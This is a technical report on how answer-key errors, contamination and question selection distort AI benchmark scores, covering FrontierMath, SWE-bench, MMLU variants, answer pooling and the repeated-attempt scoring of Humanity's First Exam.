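One of the main reasons the earlier reviews missed so much is probably that a mathematician who reads somebody else's solution can easily accept a subtle mistake, especially if solving the problem independently would take days. A model that solves the problem without relying on the written solution may get a different answer, which is a reason to look again. However, the models of 2026 may simply have been better at spotting errors.

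All scores rose after the corrections, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Excluding two public problems that don't count towards the main scores, Tier 4 has 48 problems in the first version and 41 in the second. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent on the first version, or 18 of 48. If the model failed all the faulty problems and could solve all 12 corrected ones, the corrections alone would raise its score to 30 of 41, or 73 percent. The true effect is probably smaller, since the model is unlikely to solve every corrected problem.

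The rankings stayed broadly similar, as Backlist also reports. We should expect this if all models lose credit on the same faulty problems. The gaps between models are less reliable, because errors lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Suppose one model can solve 90 percent of the problems and another 50 percent, but correct answers are marked wrong on 40 percent of the problems at every level of difficulty. The models then score 54 and 30 percent, so a real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24.

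On Tier 4's original 50 problems, a model that solved every sound problem but matched none of the faulty answers would have scored only 62 percent. Less than three months after the corrections, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set, or 40 of 41 problems. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 percent, or 36 problems. A four-problem lead on a set this small doesn't show which model is better, so Tier 4 is already saturated.

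OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so its models may have an unfair advantage. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the problems OpenAI could see with its results on those it couldn't. On Tier 4 of the first version, the model solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of the others. On Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 52 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 42 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but Epoch AI tested an earlier model on the uncorrected problems.

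A benchmark can also avoid errors in its answer key by not having one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 unsolved conjectures from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3 percent of the conjectures with a budget of $300 per problem, and the four other models resolved none.

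Lean proofs remove one source of error but leave others. Someone still has to make sure each conjecture is translated correctly into Lean, and Bloom reviewed the translations that software had produced. A model may also find a valid argument but fail to express it in Lean, so the scores partly measure skill with the language. Custom checking programs can be worse. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from another set of open problems because their checking programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. The Erdős set is nearly free of doubtful verdicts, but it currently has a severe floor effect. Four models all scored zero, so the set can't distinguish between them.

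### SWE-bench Verified and the failures that remain

The tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a reported problem and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then check the result. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that everything else still works. The model must pass all of them to get credit.

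Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were impossible or unfair. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Three engineers independently checked each task for vague descriptions, tests that could reject a correct fix, and tests that could fail because of the computer setup. The review produced the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

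Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. It ran its o3 model on each task 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent).

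In 49 of the 82 flawed tasks, the tests enforce details that the description doesn't mention. One task asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code, and the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests cover work that the description leaves out. For example, the human fix for one mathematical function settled three reported problems, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one. The remaining seven tasks have other flaws.

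These 82 tasks matter more as models improve. The table shows the share of a model's failures they would account for if the model failed all 82. The first two scores are hypothetical, and the other two are the best scores at the start and end of the six months.

| Score, percent | Failures out of 500 | Share of failures on flawed tasks, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 350 | 23 |
| 50 | 250 | 33 |
| 74.9 | about 126 | 65 |
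| 80.9 | about 96 | 86 |

As scores rise, the number of flawed tasks stays the same while the number of real failures falls. When a model scores 30 percent, its failures are mostly tasks it can't do, but at 80.9 percent most of them could be due to bad tests, and a researcher can't tell which without an audit. Rising scores thus have much the same effect as the failure screens on ImageNet, because flawed tasks become heavily concentrated among the remaining failures even if the original designers never used a model to choose the tasks.

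By the same arithmetic, if 15.4 percent of HLE's reference answers are wrong and no model ever matches a wrong answer, those errors account for 16 percent of GPT-4o's failures in early 2025 and 44 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's in September 2026.

These shares are upper limits, because models sometimes pass a flawed task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly specify. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. If a model with a score of 80.9 percent had solved 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, the other 51 would account for about 53 percent of its failures instead of 86 percent.

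OpenAI therefore had GPT-5 prompt three other models to test what they had memorized, varying its approach over 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's ID. The projects are public, so their code and release notes easily end up in training data.

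The two problems reinforce each other, because a model that remembers the original fix is more likely to pass a test that requires a name the task doesn't mention. A model that solved every sound task without such memory would score about 83.6 percent. Scores above that level increasingly suggest familiarity with the answers or lucky guesses about what the tests require. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's published coding results for GPT-6 Astra include neither test.

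### When the experts were wrong and the model was right

Specialists can also make mistakes on problems from their own research. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A leading expert could typically solve one in a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring areas would need much longer. The researchers asked contributors for the hardest problems they could devise and did not reject any because a model could solve them. Each answer is a number or sequence of numbers that is hard to guess.

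GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with access to the web and programming tools, for less than $3 per problem on average. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of its answers wrong. They then looked more closely and consulted the contributors, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After these were corrected, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case. With only 50 problems, each correction changes the score by two percentage points.

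The only remaining miss is an unusual problem that gives the model a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. No model solved it. The contributor started from the equation, and the intended solution relies on a loose reading of some terms in the question. Chandra and colleagues say they could have lowered the scores by adding more problems like it, but they wanted the set to resemble calculations physicists encounter in practice.

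The test still separates other systems. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. Each result comes from a single run, so small gaps could be due to chance. Without web access, Astra and Opus both solved 46.

Two other problems left a convention open, such as how to define a quantity. The researchers accepted the conventions they had seen in the models' answers. This is fair to the models they tested, but a future model could use another valid convention and lose credit. Correcting an answer key in response to particular models' answers can therefore favour those models, even when every correction is right.

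### What auditors miss when they check only failures

An audit of failures can find correct answers that the test rejected, but not wrong answers that it accepted. Let a be the share of questions on which the model was right but received no credit, and b the share on which it was wrong but received credit. Then

true score = reported score + a − b

An audit that covers only failures finds a, so the corrected score can only rise, and it ends up too high by b.

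The bias can be large. Guo's corrections to ImageNet-Hard raised the best model's score by only one point, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Correcting only the images the model had got wrong would have raised its score by about nine points.

The size of b depends on the type of answer. If a problem has a long numerical answer, a model is unlikely to reach the same wrong number as the person who wrote the key, unless both make the same mistake. The bias in TheoPhysEval is therefore probably small, although some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems and could have picked up errors that models tend to make. A model can match a wrong multiple-choice answer much more easily, and a software test that checks too little will pass many incomplete fixes.

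OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so the finding that 59.4 percent were flawed applies to those 138 tasks, not the other 362. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 percent of the full set, but the true share could be higher if some unreviewed tasks have tests that accept bad solutions.

OpenAI used a broader method for SWE-Bench Pro, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under human supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The engineers judged each task before they saw the automatic analysis, which should have made them less likely to just agree with it. The agents classified 27.4 percent of the 731 tasks as broken, and the engineers classified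 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test.

This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1 percent. The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken and the best model fails only 19.7 percent, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. A review of that model's failures could not have found the broken tasks it passed. The audit may have missed others, since people did not review the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

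FutureHouse avoided the bias by checking every text-only question in its two subjects, and HLE's organisers avoided most of it by reviewing samples from the whole test. Full reviews take a lot of work, but checking a random sample of a model's successes can correct the estimate with much less. Suppose a model gets credit on 900 of 1,000 questions. Auditors check all 100 failures and find that 40 of the answers were right. They also check 100 randomly chosen successes and find two wrong answers, which suggests about 18 among all 900. The corrected score is then 92.2 percent, rather than the 94 percent they would get by correcting only the failures. The estimate of 18 has a standard error of about 12 questions, so the auditors would need a larger sample to compare two models that are only a point apart. Mixing successes and failures together without labels would also keep reviewers from being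 more lenient with answers that had been marked wrong.

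## MMLU: making an old test harder with the labels it already has

Audits like these make scores more accurate but rarely make a test harder. When MMLU stopped separating the best models, researchers tried four ways to get more information from it or similar tests. They corrected its answer key, replaced some of its questions, deleted the uninformative ones, and asked models to answer several questions from one shared list of options.

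Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, presented 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The researchers estimated, partly from educated guesses, that experts would score about 89.8 percent.

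Leading models had passed 90 percent on MMLU by the end of 2024. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in March 2023, 88.7 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 91.8 for o1 that December. Researchers still use MMLU questions in experiments where they plant hints or have a user dispute a correct answer, so the quality of the answer key matters.

### Correcting the answer key

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject. The resulting set of 5,700 questions is called MMLU-Redux. The experts asked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key named that option. They sorted the errors into five kinds:

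| Kind of error | How it can happen |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include |
| Unclear options | Faulty copying turns part of a chemistry question into option A |
| No correct answer | Somebody cuts five options to four and drops the right one |
| Several correct answers | Two logical formulas are equivalent, but the key accepts only one |
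| Wrong answer in the key | The original source gives B, but MMLU gives C |

More than 9 percent of the sampled questions had errors. After adjusting for subject size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions are flawed. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 percent of its sample, followed by logical fallacies at 26 percent. College chemistry was also above 20 percent.

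If models never match the flawed answers, the highest possible score is about 93.5 percent, and o1's score of 91.8 percent means it answered about 98 percent of the sound questions correctly.

The evidence that errors change model rankings is weaker. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology once they removed the flawed questions. But the 16th place comes from a public leaderboard with at least 56 models, and the first place comes from a comparison of ten. Among those ten, Llama rose from eighth to a tie for first with three others. Only 43 virology questions remained, and the best and worst of the ten models were three questions apart.

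On the human sexuality questions, GPT-4's score supposedly fell from 91 to 43 percent. Removing flawed questions could lower the score that much only if more than 80 percent of the questions were flawed, and even in virology only 57 percent were. A technical problem in one of the test runs is more likely.

Correcting MMLU's answer key doesn't change the skill the test measures. Wolfe points out in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* that the aim was to audit the test, not to make it harder. More than 8,000 questions still need checking, but once the key is right, further correction can't keep the test challenging as models improve.

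### Replacing questions and adding options

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro* to be both harder and cleaner than MMLU. They first ran eight small models on 13,937 MMLU questions and dropped the 5,886 (42 percent) that more than four models answered correctly.

This was a fairly mild failure screen. If all eight models guess at a four-option question, five or more will be right only 2.7 percent of the time, so lucky guesses removed few hard questions. As with KAIO, the researchers screened with weaker models, which avoided penalising any of the leading ones. The screen probably still raised the share of wrong labels, as the screens on ImageNet did.

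The researchers then added questions from a website of science and engineering problems and from two collections of university-level problems, TheoremQA and SciBench. GPT-4-Turbo wrote more wrong answers to bring each question up to ten options. Experts checked the questions and answers, then reviewed the "wrong" answers that Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged as possibly right. The finished test has 12,032 questions, 57 percent of them from MMLU. Questions have an average of 9.5 options because the experts deleted some.

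Adding options can easily create errors, because a distractor written by a model may be correct. The review found 2,266 distractors that were correct, along with 350 wrong answers among the questions from MMLU. Gema and colleagues report that some errors got through, but these may be few. When experts examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on the new test, they attributed only 2 percent to errors in the answer key.

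Models scored 16 to 33 percentage points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. GPT-4o dropped from 88.7 to 72.6 percent, and its lead over GPT-4-Turbo grew from 2.2 to 8.9 points. Rewording the instructions typically changed a model's MMLU score by 4 to 5 points, but its MMLU-Pro score by only about 2.

How much of this fall comes from having ten options? Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among m options on the rest. Its expected score is

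score = k + (1 − k) / m

GPT-4o's score of 88.7 percent with four options implies k is about 0.85, so it would score 86.4 percent with ten options. Fewer lucky guesses therefore explain only about 2 of the 16 points GPT-4o lost. For Llama 3 8B, which fell from 62.7 to 35.4 percent, they explain about 7.5 of 27 points. The rest must come from harder questions and from new options tempting enough to mislead a model.

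Adding still more options would do little to reduce the points strong models gain by guessing. Going from ten options to twenty lowers the expected score by 5 points for a model that guesses on every question, but by only half a point for one that guesses on 10 percent of them. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) extends MMLU-Pro in this way with MMLU-Robust, a variant that adds plausible wrong options in stages. Such a variant can challenge strong models only if the new options are tempting, and tempting options are also the most likely to be correct by accident.

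MMLU-Pro changes the skill being tested much more than correcting the answer key does. Mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering made up 15 percent of the MMLU questions that Wang and colleagues started with, but 39 percent of MMLU-Pro. Engineering grew from 145 questions to 969, while philosophy shrank from 2,012 to 499. Writing out a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU and by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro therefore tests calculation and multi-step reasoning more than MMLU did, and a model that recalls facts well may rank lower on it.

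Models used up most of this room for improvement in about two years. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists 91.6 percent for Claude Opus 5 on MMLU-Pro. It found no MMLU scores from the frontier developers it reviewed. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro from version 4.0 of its overall index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro as a legacy test.

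MMLU-Pro is still useful for models below the frontier. Sarvam-105B scores 90.6 percent on MMLU, about the same as o1 in 2024, but 81.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, ten points behind Claude Opus 5. Designers could repeat the procedure with stronger models in the panel, but they would need new sources of questions and another expert review each time.

### Deleting questions that most models answer

It is much cheaper to delete questions without replacing them. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes an automatic method that uses seven strong open models. It first removes exact duplicates and any group of questions that looks very different from the rest, which in MMLU meant all 895 questions on moral scenarios. It then applies three filters:

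- A question is too easy if all seven models answer it correctly with more than 80 percent confidence. The method keeps a random tenth of these questions, so that later tests can show whether new models have lost the ability to answer them.
- A question has probably leaked into training data if all seven models pick the right answer, again with more than 80 percent confidence, when they see only the options.
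- Questions are near-duplicates if a language model represents them by very similar lists of numbers. The method deletes half of each such group at random.

The second filter is only a rough test for leaked questions. A model may pick the right option because the options were in its training data, or because that option is longer or more carefully worded than the others. Both kinds of question are worth removing, though for different reasons.

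The filters marked 35 percent of MMLU questions as too easy and about 4 percent as probably leaked, and removed another 3 to 5 percent as near-duplicates. This left 8,000 of the 14,042 test questions. The order of 29 models stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.978, where 1 means an identical order.

Qwen2-72B, the best model, scored 84.1 percent on the full test and 74.3 percent on the filtered one. Its score fell almost entirely because the filter deleted questions it had answered correctly. It missed about 2,230 questions on the full test and about 2,060 on the filtered one. Filtering removed 43 percent of the questions but made the test hardly any better at separating Qwen2-72B from Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen2-72B's lead grew from 1.8 to 2.9 points, but the standard error also grew because there were fewer questions, so the lead stayed at about four standard errors.

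The high rank correlation is also less impressive than it sounds, since deleting questions that all the strong models answer correctly can't change their order much. The paper also compared the scores with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Filtering raised the correlation with these rankings from 0.764 to 0.776, but a random selection of MMLU questions did nearly as well, at 0.767.

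The filter keeps the format of the questions but changes the mix of subjects. It removed 73 percent of the questions on high school government and politics but only 3 percent of those on college mathematics. Mathematics therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining test, although the shift is smaller than in MMLU-Pro.

The paper proposes reapplying the filter as models improve, but each round would leave fewer questions, and a larger share of them would have errors, as on ImageNet. Up to 11 percent of the remaining 8,000 questions could be flawed. If a newer panel confidently answered 85 percent of the original questions correctly, the first filter alone would leave about 3,300, and up to 28 percent of those could be flawed.

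The researchers tried to remove flawed questions automatically by flagging those that all the models got wrong with high confidence, but nearly half of the flagged questions had correct answer keys. Gema and colleagues had similar trouble when they asked models to look for errors in MMLU. Their most sensitive method found 84 percent of the flawed questions but also flagged many sound ones.

### Pooling the options of several questions

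Designers usually write wrong options for one question at a time, so a model can sometimes find the right answer by ruling out the others. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, make this harder by combining the options of several questions about the same text or topic. Here are three invented questions about Captain Orla, who turned away a supply ship in the earlier example:

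| Question | Correct answer | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Why does Orla turn away the supply ship? | To hide the empty mine | To contain a fever; to avoid her replacement |
| Why does the pilot come back at night? | To check the production reports | To smuggle out ore; to collect his wages |
| Why does the doctor break into the radio room? | To ask for food | To report a murder; to call her family |

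In the usual format, a model is given three options for each question. It can choose the empty mine by ruling out the fever and the replacement, since nobody is ill and no replacement is coming, without working out why Orla forged her reports. With answer pooling, the model is given all three questions and one shuffled list of nine options, and it must assign a different option to each question. Ruling out the fever and the replacement is no longer enough, because smuggling ore is also a plausible reason to turn away a ship.

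Someone who guesses has a 1 in 27 chance of getting all three questions right in the usual format. With the pool, the chance is 1/9 × 1/8 × 1/7, or 1 in 504. For N questions with M options in the pool, it is

chance of a perfect guess = (M − N)! / M!

With five four-option questions, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 when the questions are asked separately. However, models can evidently tell which options belong to which question, so they don't guess from the whole list. In the pools made from QuALITY, 82 to 97 percent of their choices came from the question's own original options. Lucky guesses are therefore more common than the formula implies.

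Eltahir and his co-authors tested 18 models on eight benchmarks, with extended reasoning turned off or set as low as possible. Every model scored lower with pooling on every benchmark it was tested on. The table shows scores on four text benchmarks for the highest-scoring model and a much smaller one. RACE is a reading test made from school exams.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.8 Flash, separate questions, percent | Gemini 3.8 Flash, pooled, percent | Qwen2.5-7B, separate questions, percent | Qwen2.5-7B, pooled, percent |
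|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 95.5 | 92.3 | 70.4 | 46.7 |
| RACE | 96.3 | 92.9 | 89.5 | 63.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 88.6 | 42.6 | 25.0 |
| GPQA | 88.7 | 81.2 | 31.6 | 23.4 |

Pooling separates weak models from strong ones better than it separates the strongest from one another. On QuALITY, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 25 to 46 points. But on MMLU-Pro, which already has about ten options per question, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only 1.2 points. The researchers didn't pool the original MMLU. Its questions would be easy to group by subject, but the MMLU-Pro result suggests that the best models might not lose much there either.

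Scores fall further if a model gets credit only when it answers every question in a group correctly. On QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 78.7 percent of the five-question groups completely right when the questions were asked separately and 68.3 percent with pooling. Most of the fall from 95.5 percent comes from requiring all five answers to be correct, since 0.955 to the fifth power is about 0.79.

This stricter score creates larger gaps between models but not necessarily clearer ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash led Gemini 3.6 Flash by 3.9 points on separate questions and by 16.3 points on complete pooled groups. But there were 1,500 questions and only 300 groups, so both leads are a little over four standard errors.

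The drop in accuracy comes mainly from having more plausible options, not a longer list. Eltahir and colleagues showed this by replacing every wrong option with a correct answer from an unrelated group. The list stayed the same length, but every text model did at least as well as it had on separate questions. This is good evidence, although the unrelated options were so easy to reject that they could have hidden a small loss of accuracy from handling the longer task.

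Some of the drop may also come from new errors in the answer key. An option taken from one question can be a correct answer to another, as happened with the extra options in MMLU-Pro. In the QuALITY pools, at least two of three screening models agreed on such a problem in 7.5 percent of the questions. If those flags are mostly right, the errors could account for all of the 3.2 points that Gemini 3.8 Flash lost.

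Pooling tests almost the same skill as the original questions but gives less credit for ruling out weak options. The model also has to keep track of which options it has used, and it can rule those out for the remaining questions. This seems to matter little, since letting five of the models use options twice changed their scores by less than 3 points.

Designers can apply pooling again by making the groups larger. When the group size rose from three QuALITY questions to six, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B got completely right fell from 35 to 9 percent. Its accuracy on individual questions fell only from 70 to 64 percent, so most of the added difficulty came from having to get more answers right at once. Larger groups also make the task longer, and at some point the test may start to measure how well a model handles long inputs.

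### Removing answers or the text

Pooling also makes it easy to test whether a model notices that the right answer is missing. In the example, a designer could delete "To hide the empty mine" from the list and allow the model to answer "none", which would then be the correct answer to the first question. A model that chose the fever would be wrong. Nobody has to write a new question or judge a free-form response.

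This variant revealed much larger differences between models than accuracy did. Eltahir and colleagues removed two of the five answers in each QuALITY group. On the questions that still had an answer, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both scored about 75 percent. On the questions left without one, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a false answer 28 percent of the time and Flash-Lite 70 percent. Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights gave false answers at least 87 percent of the time.

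Even Gemini 3.8 Flash, which lost almost nothing when the researchers pooled MMLU-Pro, gave false answers to 31 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions whose correct answers the researchers had removed. A nearly saturated test can still measure a different behaviour. But the rate of false answers depends heavily on the format. When the researchers asked the QuALITY questions separately and listed "none of these" as an option, every model gave fewer false answers, and the rates fell to between 10 and 56 percent. Most models also rejected more correct answers.

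The other variant keeps the questions and the pool but removes the text. If a model can still match the empty mine to Orla's decision, the question doesn't really test reading. Most MMLU questions stand alone, so this variant is more useful for tests like QuALITY. On QuALITY, models without the text lost 49 percent of their accuracy when the options were pooled and 56 percent when the questions were separate. Pooling alone therefore doesn't make a test depend more on its text.

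Those figures cover only questions that had passed an earlier check, in which three models tried to answer 3,972 QuALITY questions without the stories or articles. At least two of the models answered correctly on 49.7 percent of the questions, compared with 15.6 percent expected from guessing. Researchers who want to use QuALITY for debates judged by current models may therefore have to discard about half of its questions first.

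## Humanity's First Exam: demanding that easy questions be answered right every time

Most revisions of MMLU made the test harder by changing its questions or options. A designer can also keep the questions easy and require a model to answer every one correctly. A score of 97 percent is excellent on a test of ability, but someone who plans to run a model thousands of times a day needs to know about the other 3 percent. This approach requires an answer key with almost no errors.

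### Cleaning old tests until the remaining errors are real

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, call a benchmark "platinum" if its questions are clear enough and its answer key accurate enough that a model could score 100 percent. They made platinum versions of 15 older tests, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems on which leading models scored about 95 percent. They gave the questions to several models and read every question that any model got wrong. They corrected errors in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, such as a GSM8K problem that starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty.

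Of the original 3,662 questions, 3,000 remained. More than half of the removed questions came from VQA v2, the set of photograph questions with many disputed answers. On eight of the 14 text-only tests, flaws in the benchmark accounted for at least three-quarters of the models' apparent errors.

Models also made errors that a faulty answer key can't explain. On GSM8K, the average model made 10.1 errors on the original 300 questions and 5.2 on the 274 that were kept, so about half of the errors were the models' own. OpenAI's o1, the most reliable model, made no errors on ten of the 15 tests and 23 errors across the other five.

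With a clean answer key, Vendrow and colleagues could also find patterns in the errors. When they asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that 4,422 students would fill exactly 737 six-seat buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20 percent of the time.

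Like other audits that review only models' failures, the method can't find a wrong answer in the key if every model gave that same answer. Some of the tests are also too small to show near-perfect reliability. The smallest has 100 questions, and a model with a 1 percent error rate has a 37 percent chance of getting them all right. A model that answers a question correctly once might also get it wrong the next time.

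### Easy questions that models had missed

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark, released by Google DeepMind in November 2026, that asks the same easy questions repeatedly and in several versions. They first collected widely shared social media posts about silly mistakes by leading models, and used these and other sources to define 23 basic skills, such as counting objects or sorting a list. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each testing one skill.

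Each seed had to be simple to explain, solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts. This left 321 seeds.

The researchers next wrote four variants of each seed, changing names, the order of clauses or the details of a picture but keeping the logic and difficulty the same. One seed shows a text in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter of every word. Its variants use other pictures and ask about third letters, vowels or second consonants, so they test the same skill with different answers. Every variant also had to cause at least one failure on a panel that now included seven models.

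| Step | Question families left |
|---|---|
| Seeds that met the criteria | 321 |
| Seeds with four variants that also caused a failure | 315 |
| Seeds that at least three of four people solved | 251 |
| Families that passed an audit | 136 |

The audit removed a whole family if the seed, or at least two variants, had an ambiguous question, a wrong answer, a grading problem or a change in logic. Nearly half of the 251 families failed, even though at least three people had solved each seed. The researchers then dropped one variant from each remaining family, choosing a flagged variant if there was one and otherwise a redundant variant that was easy for models. The final exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four and covers 20 of the 23 skills. More than half of the questions include an image.

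So the exam's questions were partly selected because models failed them, though much less strictly than ImageNet-Hard's. Five models answered each seed four times, and one wrong answer out of the 20, even from the weakest model, was enough for the seed to qualify. If every model had a 95 percent chance of answering correctly each time, a seed would have had a 64 percent chance of qualifying. The screen still makes the exam harder than a random sample of everyday questions, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 18 models in their main comparison, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the screen could not have selected for those models' particular mistakes.

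Selecting questions that models fail also tends to collect faulty questions, so the audit is important. After testing the models, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 review one failed response for each of the 1,492 model-question pairs with a failure. It judged about 3 percent of these answers to be possibly correct or defensible. The true figure could be higher, since AI judges had missed most of ImageNet-A's known wrong labels. People tried only the seed questions, so nobody outside the project has shown that the variants are equally clear.

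Google keeps 432 of the questions private. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a public contest for new questions runs until 15 December. The contest asks for everyday questions that current models get wrong, so the next version will probably also rely on selecting questions that models fail.

### Scoring repeated attempts

Each model attempts each question six times. Let n be the number of attempts, c the number of correct ones, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The chance that one randomly chosen attempt is correct is

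pass@1 = c / n

The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the chance that all k are correct is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*τ-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents in customer service, introduced pass^k because a company needs an agent to handle the same request correctly every time. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run several attempts through a reliable check and keep one that works. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many evaluations of agents report only pass@1, often from a single run.

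With six attempts and k set to 4, as in the exam, the scores for one question are:

| Correct attempts out of six | pass@1, percent | pass@4, percent | pass^4, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| 4 | 67 | 100 | 7 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 17 | 67 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One failure in six costs a model two-thirds of its pass^4 score on that question but nothing on pass@4.

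The family scores combine the four related questions. If their pass@k scores are a₁ to a₄ and their pass^k scores are b₁ to b₄, then

family pass@k = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)(1 − a₄)

family pass^k = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ × b₄

Family pass^4 is therefore the chance of 16 correct answers in a row, four on each question. If a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six, its score is 33 percent. If it instead fails one of six tries on each of two questions, its score is 11 percent. Kelly and colleagues use the average score over the 136 families as their main measure.

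### Failures that repeat

The next table shows seven of the 18 models, each at its highest tested level of reasoning effort. The last column is calculated from each model's pass@1 and shows what family pass^4 would be if every attempt were independent and had that same chance of success.

| Model | pass@1, percent | pass@4, percent | pass^4, percent | Family pass^4, percent | Family pass^4 if attempts were independent, percent |
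|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 | 0.2 |

GPT-6.2 Astra answers correctly on 97.8 percent of single attempts. If attempts were independent, it would get all sixteen attempts at a family of four questions right about 70 percent of the time (0.978^16). The measured figure is 92.4 percent because Astra's failures cluster in a few questions. If it got the same 97.8 percent of questions right every time and the rest wrong every time, repeating a question would make no difference. Its score would then be about 91.5 percent (0.978^4), which is close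 to the measured result.

Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are also nearly equal, so it rarely gets a question right on some attempts and wrong on others. Nearly all of its errors come from about 11 of the 544 questions, which it fails almost every time. Other models are less consistent. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions with mixed results.

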